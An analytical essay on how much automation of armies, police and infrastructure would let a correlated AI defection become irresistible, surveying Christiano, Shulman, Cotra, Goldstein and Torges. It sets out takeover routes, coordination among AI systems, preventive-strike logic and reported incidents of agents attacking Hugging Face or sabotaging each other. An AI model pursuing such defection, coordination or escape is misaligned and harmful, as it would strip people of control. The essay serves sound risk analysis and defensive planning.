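# How much of policing, military force and infrastructure must be automated before joint AI defection becomes irresistible

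## What joint AI defection is and why physical force matters

Joint AI defection is a hypothetical event in which many deployed AI systems stop obeying the people they work for, or act against them, at about the same time. A single disobedient system is usually manageable, because its owners can switch it off and call on engineers, police and, at the extreme, soldiers for help. If those people also depend on AI systems that defect at the same time, they may be unable to help. A defection is irresistible when nothing people could physically do, even all acting together, would restore their control. How close a society is to that point depends largely on how much of its policing, armed force and infrastructure runs on AI.

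### Agents and misalignment

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Today it is usually a large language model connected to software tools. It plans, writes and runs code, operates other programs and may delegate parts of the work to other agents, often with nobody checking each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, treats agents as a special concern because their mistakes can do harm before anyone can intervene.

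*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues what that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues something unintended. Misalignment covers trivial cases, such as an agent that games a test, and alarming ones, such as an agent that deceives its operators to avoid correction. A misaligned system can still be under control if restrictions and monitoring contain it.

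Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that would help an AI system resist its operators, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The evidence was weak mostly because the studies used artificial test settings, and the results may not carry over to real use. The studies also tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which newer models have since surpassed.

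The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for a loss of control: AI systems that can undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The automation of armies, police forces and power grids is part of the deployment environment, the one requirement that governments can settle through ordinary decisions about what to buy and whom to employ.

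### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The idea goes back to the essay *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wanted to replace the stock image of a single malicious machine that surprises its makers. He did not claim that the individual worries in it were new. The essay contributed a sequence of events, which he called a correlated automation failure.

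The risk starts in training, when developers search through enormous numbers of possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. Some of the systems this produces may seek influence for its own sake. They will score well too, because doing the job well gets them deployed and trusted, which gives them influence. Selecting for systems that seem nice does not obviously help, since seeming nice then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

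Reliance then grows for ordinary commercial reasons. At this stage an influence-seeking system gains most by being useful, such as by earning money for its owners or giving sensible policy advice. Christiano imagined some failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources to protect itself from decommissioning. People fix these problems as they appear. If they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that might persuade them to cut back on automation despite the expense.

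Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. There may be no visible sign of this change, but an AI system that seeks influence would now gain more from the aftermath of a breakdown than from continuing to behave well.

The break probably comes with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because a weakened society loses its ability to recover before a healthy one would. A few AI systems fail under the strain. Their failures worsen the disruption and expose other systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in, so these fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes of their own.

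Christiano also described an ending without any overt catastrophe. Leaders still hold formal authority over police forces, bureaucracies and armies whose work is now automated. A military leader gives an order and it has no effect. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of automated systems, and "at that point the game may be up".

In this story, some AI systems malfunction because conditions have changed, and others take advantage of the confusion. A cascade of malfunctions would be terrible, but people could in principle repair it. The opportunistic systems would make the loss permanent. Christiano's essay also gives few quantities. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained in a later comment on the essay that it did not distinguish recoverable shocks from irrecoverable ones. It leaves open whether the AI systems would need to control militaries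 or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from defeating them one by one. Ngo became less confident in the scenario as a result. Christiano's own median outcome was that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he never presented this scenario as the expected future.

### Why many systems might turn at once

The simplest reason is common origin. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all. A standard formula expresses how little independence is left. If *N* agents make errors with an average pairwise correlation ρ, they are worth only

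N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten copies of a model into a simulated prediction market and found a correlation of about 0.68, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation a million copies would be worth about 1.5.

Buying from several developers helps less than one might hope, because models from different developers often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard and found that when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *The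 Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning are the likely causes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, warn that the number of agents, providers or model families in a population is a poor guide to whether its members will fail together.

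*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the apparent excess of agreement in these figures depends heavily on the baseline, since two models may err together simply because some questions are hard. More importantly, a shared wrong answer on a quiz is very different from a shared refusal to obey, and nobody has measured how correlated refusals would be across the systems that run armies or power grids. The studies do establish that separate companies can unintentionally build the same weakness into their products.

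Agents can also influence one another after deployment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently on a test organised themselves into a group, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation sees in this a risk of "sudden turns", in which messages from peers or some feature of a shared environment could tip many agents in the same direction at once, even without a long-held secret plan. He limits how far he generalises from the case, because the agents that found the group were probably already looking for ways to cheat and OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the test.

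AI systems could also defect together out of calculation. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compared their position to that of people before a revolt or a coup. While takeover is impossible, each system does best by obeying, because the others would help people stop it. Once joint action could succeed, each system does what it expects the others to do, so both general obedience and general defection can sustain themselves. A war that weakens human oversight could tip the systems from obedience into defection, as could a few early defections that make success look more likely to the rest.

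Automation therefore raises the damage a defection would do and also makes one easier to start. With more automation, a takeover needs fewer AI systems, so each potential defector has to rely less on others joining. Christiano likewise argued that where AI systems could very easily overpower people, a few defections might be enough to set off the rest.

Ngo had doubted this part of the story from the beginning. In a comment on the 2019 essay, he argued that the most influential AI systems would police each other because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He added that the world's leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that many military commanders broke away in the same period during the Chinese warlord era, without especially strong coordination. He thought today's leaders don't launch coups mainly because they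 can't see what they would gain, whereas AI systems might expect people to take back their influence unless they acted first. Ngo granted that much depends on scale. He thought coordination looked difficult among systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries.

### Systems that serve rival states

Ajeya Cotra suggests on her blog *Planned Obsolescence* that rivalry between states could fail as a safeguard against AI defection. If one country's military AI defected, another country's forces would still be there under different commanders. But if the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even without a shared goal, because each would gain more from a bargain with the other than from continuing to serve its own side.

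For this suggestion, Cotra assumes that every major military has become wholly dependent on AI for protection against the others, that developers train these systems in broadly similar ways, and that the training rewards attempts to undermine human control. Both systems must be severely misaligned, since a loyal one would have every reason to expose the offer. They would also need some way to reach a bargain and trust each other to keep it, which would be difficult for two systems built to fight each other. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar view of the balance of power in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog *Cold Takes*. He argues that if AI systems are willing to coordinate against people, the balance depends on the total strength of each side, regardless of how many companies or governments own the machines.

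Some evidence suggests that AIs may not cooperate easily, even when they are copies of the same model. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave copies of its Claude model conflicting goals in a shared codebase, telling each to convert it to a different programming language. The copies tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage. However, the experiment did not offer them a prize that they could win only by joining forces, and such a prize is central to Cotra's argument.

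### Outages, coups and slow decline

In its first hours, a joint defection might look like a very large outage, but failed equipment does not resist repair. Christiano saw the difference in the aftermath of a defection, when people would still face a set of capable, influence-seeking systems that they could probably not get rid of. When a listener at his 2023 talk objected that losing the power grid alone could already kill a large part of humanity, he did not dispute that ordinary machines can fail catastrophically, but said the striking claim was that AI systems might want to take over. He also guessed, in February 2023, that if every deep-learning system then in existence had turned on people at once, people would probably have been all right. Reliance on AI has grown a great deal since then.

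A coup by people who use AI differs from a joint defection because the AI systems obey the plotters. Cotra worries about a leading AI company whose systems are secretly loyal to its chief executive while the police and armed forces depend on them. The physical weakness is much the same in both cases, since an army that cannot operate without its AI cannot use force against that AI or the people who command it. But others can arrest, bribe or dissuade human plotters, and if the plotters win, some people remain in charge.

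Humans may also lose control gradually. The first half of Christiano's essay describes AI getting ever better at meeting targets that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, while people become less able to get what they care about. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, as opposed to the active kind, in which AI systems work to undermine oversight. No army refuses an order in the passive case, so thresholds for armed force have little direct bearing on it, but such a loss could still gradually bring a society to one of those thresholds.

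### Three routes to physical control

Physical force matters because people can still use it when they no longer control their software. They can cut the power to a data centre or send troops to occupy it. Karnofsky thinks that AI could defeat humanity, but he accepts that this is a real obstacle, because most of the AIs' servers would be in a few concentrated areas that people could attack or shut down. In 2019, the researcher Carl Shulman urged Christiano to state plainly that his scenario ends with AI commanding overwhelming military force.

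In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, describes how AI might seize power, though he thinks it unlikely. He says AI would have to want to seize power, be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and be given the chance by careless people. It would then have to follow one of three routes, or combine them.

First, an AI could take over the existing arsenal. In the version Steckler encounters most often, it seizes drones and other systems that the military has built and put under AI control. Second, it could build a new arsenal in its own factories, in automated factories it captures, or by persuading people to do the manufacturing. Third, it could get armed forces to stand down. It could threaten, extort or cajole leaders into giving the order, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that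 nobody dares to fight back.

The amount of automation matters mainly when AIs take over existing arsenals. In that case people have supplied the weapons, and the AIs' initial strength depends on the share of those weapons they control on the day they defect. Building a new arsenal depends on time, industrial capacity and, for now, human labor. A stand-down depends on what leaders decide and whether their troops comply, although a threat is more persuasive from an opponent that already controls part of the army.

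A low level of automation would not close every route to an AI takeover. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trains the first AI with roughly human intellectual abilities could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies could earn money, recruit human allies and acquire protected sites for making weapons, without controlling any automated military units at first. He also thought that a world with few AI systems might be more dangerous in many ways, because one system could copy itself widely and meet little competition. Steckler doubts that AIs could take over existing arsenals, because he does not expect the US military to hand over enough of its equipment to make that possible.

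## What it means for a defection to be irresistible

A joint defection is irresistible if no action physically open to a united humanity would restore human control. An action is physically open if people could carry it out by hand or with the tools, weapons and communications that still work for them. This includes refusing to work, since a general strike could defeat AI systems that need human labour and cannot force people to supply it. It excludes giving orders that only a defecting machine could execute. Control is restored when people can again stop, correct or replace the AI systems, so a truce in which the systems leave people unharmed but answer to nobody would not restore it.

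Since no war has a certain outcome, the definition is easier to apply as a probability. Let *A* be the set of plans open to a united humanity at the moment of defection, and let P(*a*) be the chance that plan *a* restores human control. The defection is irresistible when

max P(*a*) ≈ 0, taken over all plans *a* in *A*.

A defection is irresistible if even the best plan for resisting it would fail, however unlikely people are to choose that plan. Whether a defection is irresistible can change from week to week. One that people could have put down in its first days may become irresistible once the AI systems have built more weapons or secured their own electricity.

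Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a similar idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They call AI systems low-power if people can reliably control them however much the systems' interests conflict with people's, and high-power if they "could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to". Moderate-power systems lie in between and would run a real risk by fighting. These categories describe the AI's abilities, whereas irresistibility also depends on what people can still run without it. The same model might be easy to defeat in a country whose police and power stations can work without it, and impossible to defeat in one where they cannot.

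### Four weaker conditions

Many situations that look hopeless do not meet this definition. People may still be able to resist, but with one of these difficulties:

- Resistance is ruinous. Some plan would work, at a price such as the loss of most large cities.
- Resistance needs unity. People would win if their governments pooled their forces, but any government that fights alone will lose.
- Resistance is slow. People lose at first, keep enough to rebuild, and regain control only after a long delay.
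- Nobody orders resistance. The means exist, but the people with authority over them are afraid, deceived, or unsure that anything is wrong.

Several of these can hold at once, and one can cause another. If resistance would bring ruinous losses, leaders have a reason not to order it, and a quarrel over who should bear those losses can break up an alliance. A population that could resist but never does will lose control just as surely as one that has no means to resist, but the two cases need different remedies. Extra infantry will not help a government that refuses to use the infantry it has, and a mutual defence treaty is useless if none of its members has a working army.

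### Shulman and Christiano on robot armies

Carl Shulman, pressing Christiano in comments to be plainer about military force, wrote that "all armies worth anything at that point are robotic", so humanity could not fight back even if it were unified. This is very close to the definition of irresistible. By this standard, defection becomes irresistible when AI-run forces are stronger than all the forces humanity could field together, which implies that AI has taken over nearly all serious military power.

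Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the story but expected people to lose before that point. He replied that failure should come soon after it becomes possible, and that "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He also worried that talk of robots defeating a united humanity would make unity and stability look like a solution, when he thought they would only give people more time. On this view, the threshold that matters in practice is lower than the one for defeating a united humanity, because the AI systems only have to defeat the people who would resist. How much lower depends on how divided people are.

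Shulman and Christiano ended up fairly close. Shulman accepted that AI could act earlier against a divided humanity, and that tools other than armies might be enough, but he insisted that AI ends up in control of coercive force either way. Christiano conceded that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" had understated the end state. Shulman's threshold is the right one for the strict definition, but governments also need Christiano's, because a country could already be in serious danger when its army is still far from fully robotic.

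In the same exchange, Shulman imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control, with both kinds of state coexisting. If Japan and its allies were too weak to reverse the takeovers, the defection would be irresistible in the United States and China even though people in Japan had never lost control. Anyone who calls a defection irresistible therefore has to specify where it is irresistible.

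In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a later interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described two versions of an AI takeover. If the AI systems wait, people themselves build a robotic industry and military far larger than everything under direct human control, perhaps within months. The systems then take over by ignoring an order, as in Christiano's essay. If the systems move earlier, they need human allies. Shulman cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local peoples who resented Aztec rule made up the overwhelming majority of the attacking force. An AI could similarly offer technology to a country that had fallen behind, in return for land and workers.

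Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman answered that each government might fear that if it refused the deal, another would accept. Every such bargain would reduce the force the AI needed of its own and leave people without the unity they needed to resist.

### When AI becomes too costly to switch off

Even without any hostile act, people might also lose the ability to resist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could cause this. Firms that decline to use AI fall behind firms that use it. As AI-managed operations set the pace, other firms need more AI to keep up, and systems that began by writing emails come to run departments and supply chains. Eventually society reaches what the paper calls "irreversible entanglement", in which essential infrastructure and markets cannot be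 separated from AI without risking collapse. By then, people have lost the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Armies follow the same path, because a force with AI would outmatch one without it.

This account mostly describes a loss of will. The off switch still works, but using it becomes increasingly harmful. If people would use it once they had accepted the harm, and would be in charge afterwards, then resistance is ruinous but possible. The military part of the argument is mainly a problem of unity, since a country that gives up its AI is outmatched only if its rivals keep theirs.

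The lost skills are different, because if nobody remembers how to run a refinery or a rail network by hand, determination alone will not get it running within a week. A collapse could also destroy the means of resistance indirectly, if the people holding the data centres ran out of food and fuel before they had rebuilt anything. Entanglement becomes irresistible when people could not survive the shutdown long enough to finish it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure how near any society is to that point, and their argument does not support a word as strong as "irreversible".

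This argument also applies better to AI systems that are still serving people. Once the systems have openly stopped, people lose much less by switching them off. A clever defector would therefore keep essential services running. If AI systems refused orders from the army and police but continued to deliver electricity and food, people would still have a great deal to lose by fighting them.

### Why people and AI might fight

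War wastes resources, so two sides with conflicting interests usually have reason to settle. Political scientists use James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model to explain why wars happen anyway. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power.

Suppose people and AI systems dispute a pot of resources worth 1. War gives the AI systems a chance *p* of taking the pot, but destroys a fraction *d* of it whoever wins. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI systems and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to people. These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot, so both sides should always prefer some division of it to war. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and any deal that gives the AI systems between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than fighting.

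The deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI systems put their own chance of winning at 70 percent, while people put it at 40 percent. The systems will demand at least 0.56 of the pot and people at least 0.48, which add up to more than the whole pot. In general, no deal is possible once the AI systems' estimate of their chances exceeds the human estimate by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points in this example.

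Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree widely about who would win. Nobody can convert a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. Both sides would have reasons to bluff. He also thinks many people would refuse to see AI systems as opponents at all, and would in effect put their own chance of winning at 100 percent. A government could fail to realize that defection had already become irresistible, and an AI could attack because it wrongly believed people were helpless.

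Even if people and AI systems agree on the odds of winning a war, they may still fight if those odds are changing. Imagine two equal periods with a pot of 1 in each. The AI systems have a 10 percent chance of winning a war now and a 90 percent chance later, and a war now would settle both periods and destroy a fifth of both pots. By fighting now, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1.28, which is all of the first pot plus 0.28 of the second, because the AI systems could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting later. Even an offer of the entire first pot would not prevent war, because the AI systems cannot commit to giving people a larger share of the second. This is the logic of preventive war, and Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. An AI that foresees such an attack has a reason to strike first.

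Goldstein had growing AI capabilities in mind, but handing over more weapons and infrastructure would shift the odds in the same way. Compromise over an off switch is hard because it also shifts the odds. An AI that accepts the switch is weaker in every later dispute, as are people who give it up.

Salib and Goldstein reach a bleaker result with a simpler game. If people and AI systems leave each other alone, each side receives 3,000. If one side attacks a passive opponent, the attacker receives 5,000 and the victim receives nothing. If both attack, each receives 1,000. Attacking gives a side more whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. In this game, an attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, and that order rests on the assumption that the attacker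 has the advantage.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) instead describes an assurance game, in which peace and war are both stable and the outcome depends on what each side expects. Salib and Goldstein's version becomes an assurance game as soon as the reward for attacking a passive opponent drops below 3,000 for both sides. Human forces that could survive a surprise attack would lower that reward for the AI systems, and so might keep the peace even if they could not win without heavy losses. But people must also have little to gain by shutting down an AI that is leaving them alone, or the AI will still have a reason to move first. Both models treat "humans" as a single player, which leaves out the disunity that worried Christiano.

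The bargaining model also shows what people could still get after the threshold. When *p* reaches 1, they can expect nothing from fighting, and the most that a purely self-interested AI would concede is *d*, the part of the pot that a war would destroy. Goldstein notes that the costs of conflict shrink as one side becomes vastly stronger, so *d* would tend towards zero too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that people can affect an AI in such bargaining through the resources they supply, such as labour and chips, and through the costs they can impose. Losing a war would remove much of their power to impose costs, but their labour could still earn them reasonable terms for as long as the AI needed it.

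### Deterrence before any fighting

An AI with a weapon of mass destruction might not need to win a war. Shulman told Patel that an AI able to kill most people with a biological weapon would deal with governments as a nuclear superpower does. He did not think this would be enough to take over everything, but it might deter a government from destroying the AI's server farms, which would otherwise be an obvious response. Patel objected that leaders would know the AI was aiming for a takeover, so they should prefer terrible losses to complete defeat. Shulman replied that they would be choosing between certain death now and promises that might turn out to be true.

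In that standoff, resistance is physically possible but nobody orders it, and it may not stay possible. In Shulman's example, the AI demands to be left alone while it builds robots and factories that can survive without people. A government that gives in during the first week could have no effective plan left a year later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise argue that the only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it reached superintelligence, and that this could tempt both sides to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

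People can make threats too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a peace is stable if AI systems see that an attack could lead to their own destruction. Shulman was less confident because training constantly creates and deletes copies of AI systems, so the resulting systems may care little whether any one copy survives. They might accept mutual destruction as long as a few copies survived with the equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. He acknowledged that such equipment would have to be very large with present technology, which gives human threats considerable force for now.

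King's College London's *Shall we play a game* reports on 21 simulated nuclear crises in which AI models never used any of the eight de-escalatory options available to them, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When one model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models had nothing of their own at stake, so this is weak evidence of how they would act to protect themselves. But the results are still a reason not to assume that an AI would back down when a human leader would.

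### Hard cases

Even if AI runs every vehicle, ship and aircraft in an army and all of them defect, the defection is resistible as long as people hold a working physical shutdown. The shutdown has to work while the army is trying to prevent it, so people must be able to reach the switch, and its signal cannot travel over a network that the AI controls. Withholding fuel takes longer than a shutdown, because the machines can fight until their tanks are empty.

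Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence, since it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. This objection applies more strongly to shutting down an AI than to disabling its weapons, because a copy on a distant server cannot drive a tank that has no fuel. But disabling the weapons would leave the country without an army until it built another, and the AI would still be at large. Salib and Goldstein cite RAND researcher Michael Vermeer's view that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet worldwide.

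A few defecting units with nuclear weapons may be a tiny part of a country's armed forces. People could surround them, cut off their supplies and eventually overrun them, but the units could use their weapons first. Goldstein borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty fails to overpower a man with six bullets because its members cannot coordinate. Goldstein uses it to suggest how people might keep AI systems from uniting, but here people are in the mob's position. Resistance would be ruinous, and perhaps nobody would order it, but it would still be possible. It would become impossible if the weapons could destroy every force capable of retaking control, or if fear of them protected the AI until it no longer needed people. The share of combat power that defects is therefore a poor guide to whether people can resist when a small part of that power can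 do most of the damage.

Suppose, finally, that people win after a year without electricity. The defection was resistible because they regained control. This would be true even if a large part of the population had died, as long as the survivors could govern themselves and keep the AI systems in check. The definition deliberately sets no limit on how much harm people suffer, so a resistible defection may still be intolerable.

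It is less clear that people could win such a war, since they would have to rebuild their forces faster than the AI systems grew stronger. Shulman thought a late insurgency would fail. When Patel pointed to the Taliban and the Viet Cong, Shulman replied that the American military had been able to destroy any fixed position, and that ethical, legal and reputational limits had kept it from suppressing the insurgents. An AI might have no such limits, and could watch people through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. But that surveillance also needs electricity, so if the blackout reached the phones, networks and data centres, the AI systems would lose much of the advantage Shulman described, unless they had their own power supply.

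## How to measure dependence on AI

The share of a force or service that AI runs can be a badly misleading measure of its dependence on AI. Two ambulance services might each hand a tenth of their work to AI. In the first, AI writes up patient records, and if it stopped, crews would go back to filling in forms. In the second, AI decides which ambulance goes where. If it stopped and nobody remembered how to dispatch by radio, most of the other nine-tenths of the service would sit idle.

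A better measure is how much of the function people lose after they have used every fallback that works. If a service normally delivers an output *Q*, and people can deliver *Q′* without the AI, its dependence is

D = 1 − Q′/Q.

This might be 0.02 for the first ambulance service and 0.8 for the second. The value changes over time, since a fallback may take days to start and may run short of staff or fuel within weeks. Each system also needs two values of *D*, one for an AI that stops working and one for an AI that turns hostile. The second is usually higher because a hostile AI can also sabotage the fallback.

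*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) sorts the AI systems a firm uses by how critical they are and how easily the firm could do without them. A system is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider in reasonable time, degradable if the firm could fall back on manual work or simple fixed rules, and irreducible if there is no fallback. This classification works well for an outage at one supplier. In a joint defection, however, the replacement model may defect too, so a system that looked substitutable could turn out to be irreducible.

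The same caution applies to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), which recommends that armed forces be able either to swap one model for another or to keep operating in a degraded mode. Only the degraded mode would help much against a joint defection, and only if it runs without AI.

Percentages are also hard to compare because people count different things. The US military classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the human operator's role, however sophisticated the technology (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the official categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military should treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon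 system in its own right. A count of robots and drones would leave out that software. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, so even official US figures may not stay comparable for long.

### Four kinds of automation

It helps to separate AI that advises people, AI that carries out a task under a human operator, AI that acts alone, and AI that commands other units.

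An advisory AI produces forecasts, target lists or plans, and a person decides what to do with them. If it stops, people lose speed and some accuracy, and they may lose more than they expect if their own skills have faded. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that after endoscopists had worked with AI for 12 weeks, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell by 21 percent once the AI was gone, which is a serious loss but far from a collapse. The paper's own mathematical model predicts that human ability will collapse suddenly once AI becomes good enough, and that people could keep most of their skill by doing a fifth of their tasks unaided. The model is very simple and was inspired by bacteria that lose genes they no longer need, so it is a weak basis for predicting how an army staff would fare.

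A hostile AI adviser does its damage through the people who trust it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that such tools could lead a military to misidentify targets or escalate a conflict even while a human remains formally in control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes the point with the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a missile warning to be false. Petrov had one alarm to consider and time to doubt it, but someone who has to approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is only rubber-stamping them. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, also doubts that keeping a "human in the loop" removes the danger. An official tally would still count such a system as under human control. Once people discover that an adviser is hostile, they can ignore it, and it then does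 no more further harm than a broken one.

A human operator supervising an AI can in principle take over its task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades AI agents by the role left to the user. At the second of its five levels the user can take control at any point, while at the fifth the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Taking over is harder when one person supervises many machines. If an operator watches twenty drones and can fly only one by hand, losing the AI means losing 95 percent of the drones' work, even though every drone had a human operator. If the AI turns hostile, the operator can take over only through an override that does not depend on the AI's software.

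AI that acts alone includes weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. If such a system stops, people lose all of its output unless they have spare crews and machines, and if it turns hostile, they also have to fight it. For example, an army of 100 equal units, 30 of which act alone, has 70 left if those 30 stop. If the 30 defect, the remaining 70 also have to fight them. A pumping station cannot fight people in this way, though a hostile controller could wreck the pumps before anybody cut its power.

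AI that commands other units is the hardest kind to measure as a percentage, because one program may direct hundreds of vehicles or people. If the program stops, those units still work but lack coordination until someone else can give them orders. A program that turns hostile can use every unit that keeps obeying it.

Some commanding systems look like office software, such as a scheduler that decides which units receive fuel or a login system that decides whose orders count as genuine. Both have a good deal of power over the units. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a study of AI agents that run computing infrastructure, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) put agents that can change whether a civilian order takes effect in a separate class. They warn that several agents with lesser powers can jointly acquire this ability without anyone granting it.

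### Torges on control nodes

How much harm a hostile commander can do depends on whether its subordinates would refuse a bad order. Torges (2026) bases a measure of risk on this in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought.

Torges describes an army as a network of control nodes, each of them a person or system whose orders direct part of the force. Each level breaks an order from the top, such as "take and hold this island", into smaller orders for the level below, until someone is steering a particular ship to a particular place. Whoever gives the top order controls the force only because everyone underneath translates it faithfully. Armies therefore demand obedience, but they leave a little room for judgement. An officer may question an order that does not fit what the unit can see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is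 plainly unlawful. This discretion means that a treacherous senior commander or an order forged by an enemy does not automatically corrupt everyone below.

Suppose machines that always obey replace the people in a military chain of command. Torges sees this starting at the bottom, with plans for one crewed aircraft to direct several autonomous drones instead of human wingmen, who could have hesitated. At the next level, a lead drone receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and assigns the individual attacks itself. In principle, the replacement could continue upwards until one human commands a fully automated force. Such a force would be extremely fast and coherent, but nothing in it would resist a corrupted order.

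The danger grows well before that limit. A handful of nodes is much easier to corrupt than a thousand, and Torges argues that the danger depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. Torges adds that this number falls by default with every human who leaves the chain.

The number of separate failures needed to compromise a decisive part of an army can vary widely even when the automated share stays the same. Suppose an army has 1,000 equal units, AI runs 800 of them, and half the force is decisive. If every unit has its own independent controller, an attacker must corrupt 500 controllers. If ten AI commanders direct 80 units each, corrupting seven is enough, because together they direct 560 units. If those ten commanders are copies of one model, a single flaw could compromise all of them.

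Torges sees three sources of danger in this concentration. Outsiders could hack a powerful node. The few people left in the chain could use it to stage a coup. The machines could make disastrous errors or, if they were misaligned, use their place in the chain against the government. He doubts that armies will refrain from automating, for much the same competitive reasons that Hendrycks and colleagues gave.

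Governments have dealt with a similar problem before, since a handful of people control enormous destructive power through nuclear weapons. Torges draws three safeguards from the way nuclear states handle it:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic authentication helps with this, as does hardening the systems that carry the orders.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one node can reach, and avoids weaknesses that all the nodes share. A corrupted node then causes a partial catastrophe instead of a total one.
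- Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves. Either more than one party must agree before the force acts, or subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their own control from hackers and faulty machines. They often resist soundness because it limits what they can do, and introducing it usually requires their agreement. For example, Wellerstein (2020) found that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the head of state alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who have kept that power to themselves seem unlikely to willingly accept a veto over their drones.

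For joint defection, though, containment probably matters most. Torges's argument starts from perfectly loyal machines, and requiring two people to approve an order does little good if the machines ignore orders. Authentication can prove that an order came from the proper AI commander, but not that the commander faithfully translated the instructions it received. Machines that refuse unlawful orders would restore part of the old safeguard, but would also have some discretion to disobey. Containment limits the damage whatever the cause, provided the parts of the force really are separate, which ten commands all running the same model would not be.

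### The smallest set of failures that blocks every recovery

Counting nodes within an army leaves out the other ways people might regain control, such as cutting the power or sending in the police. Sahoo and Shenk's study suggests how to count those too.

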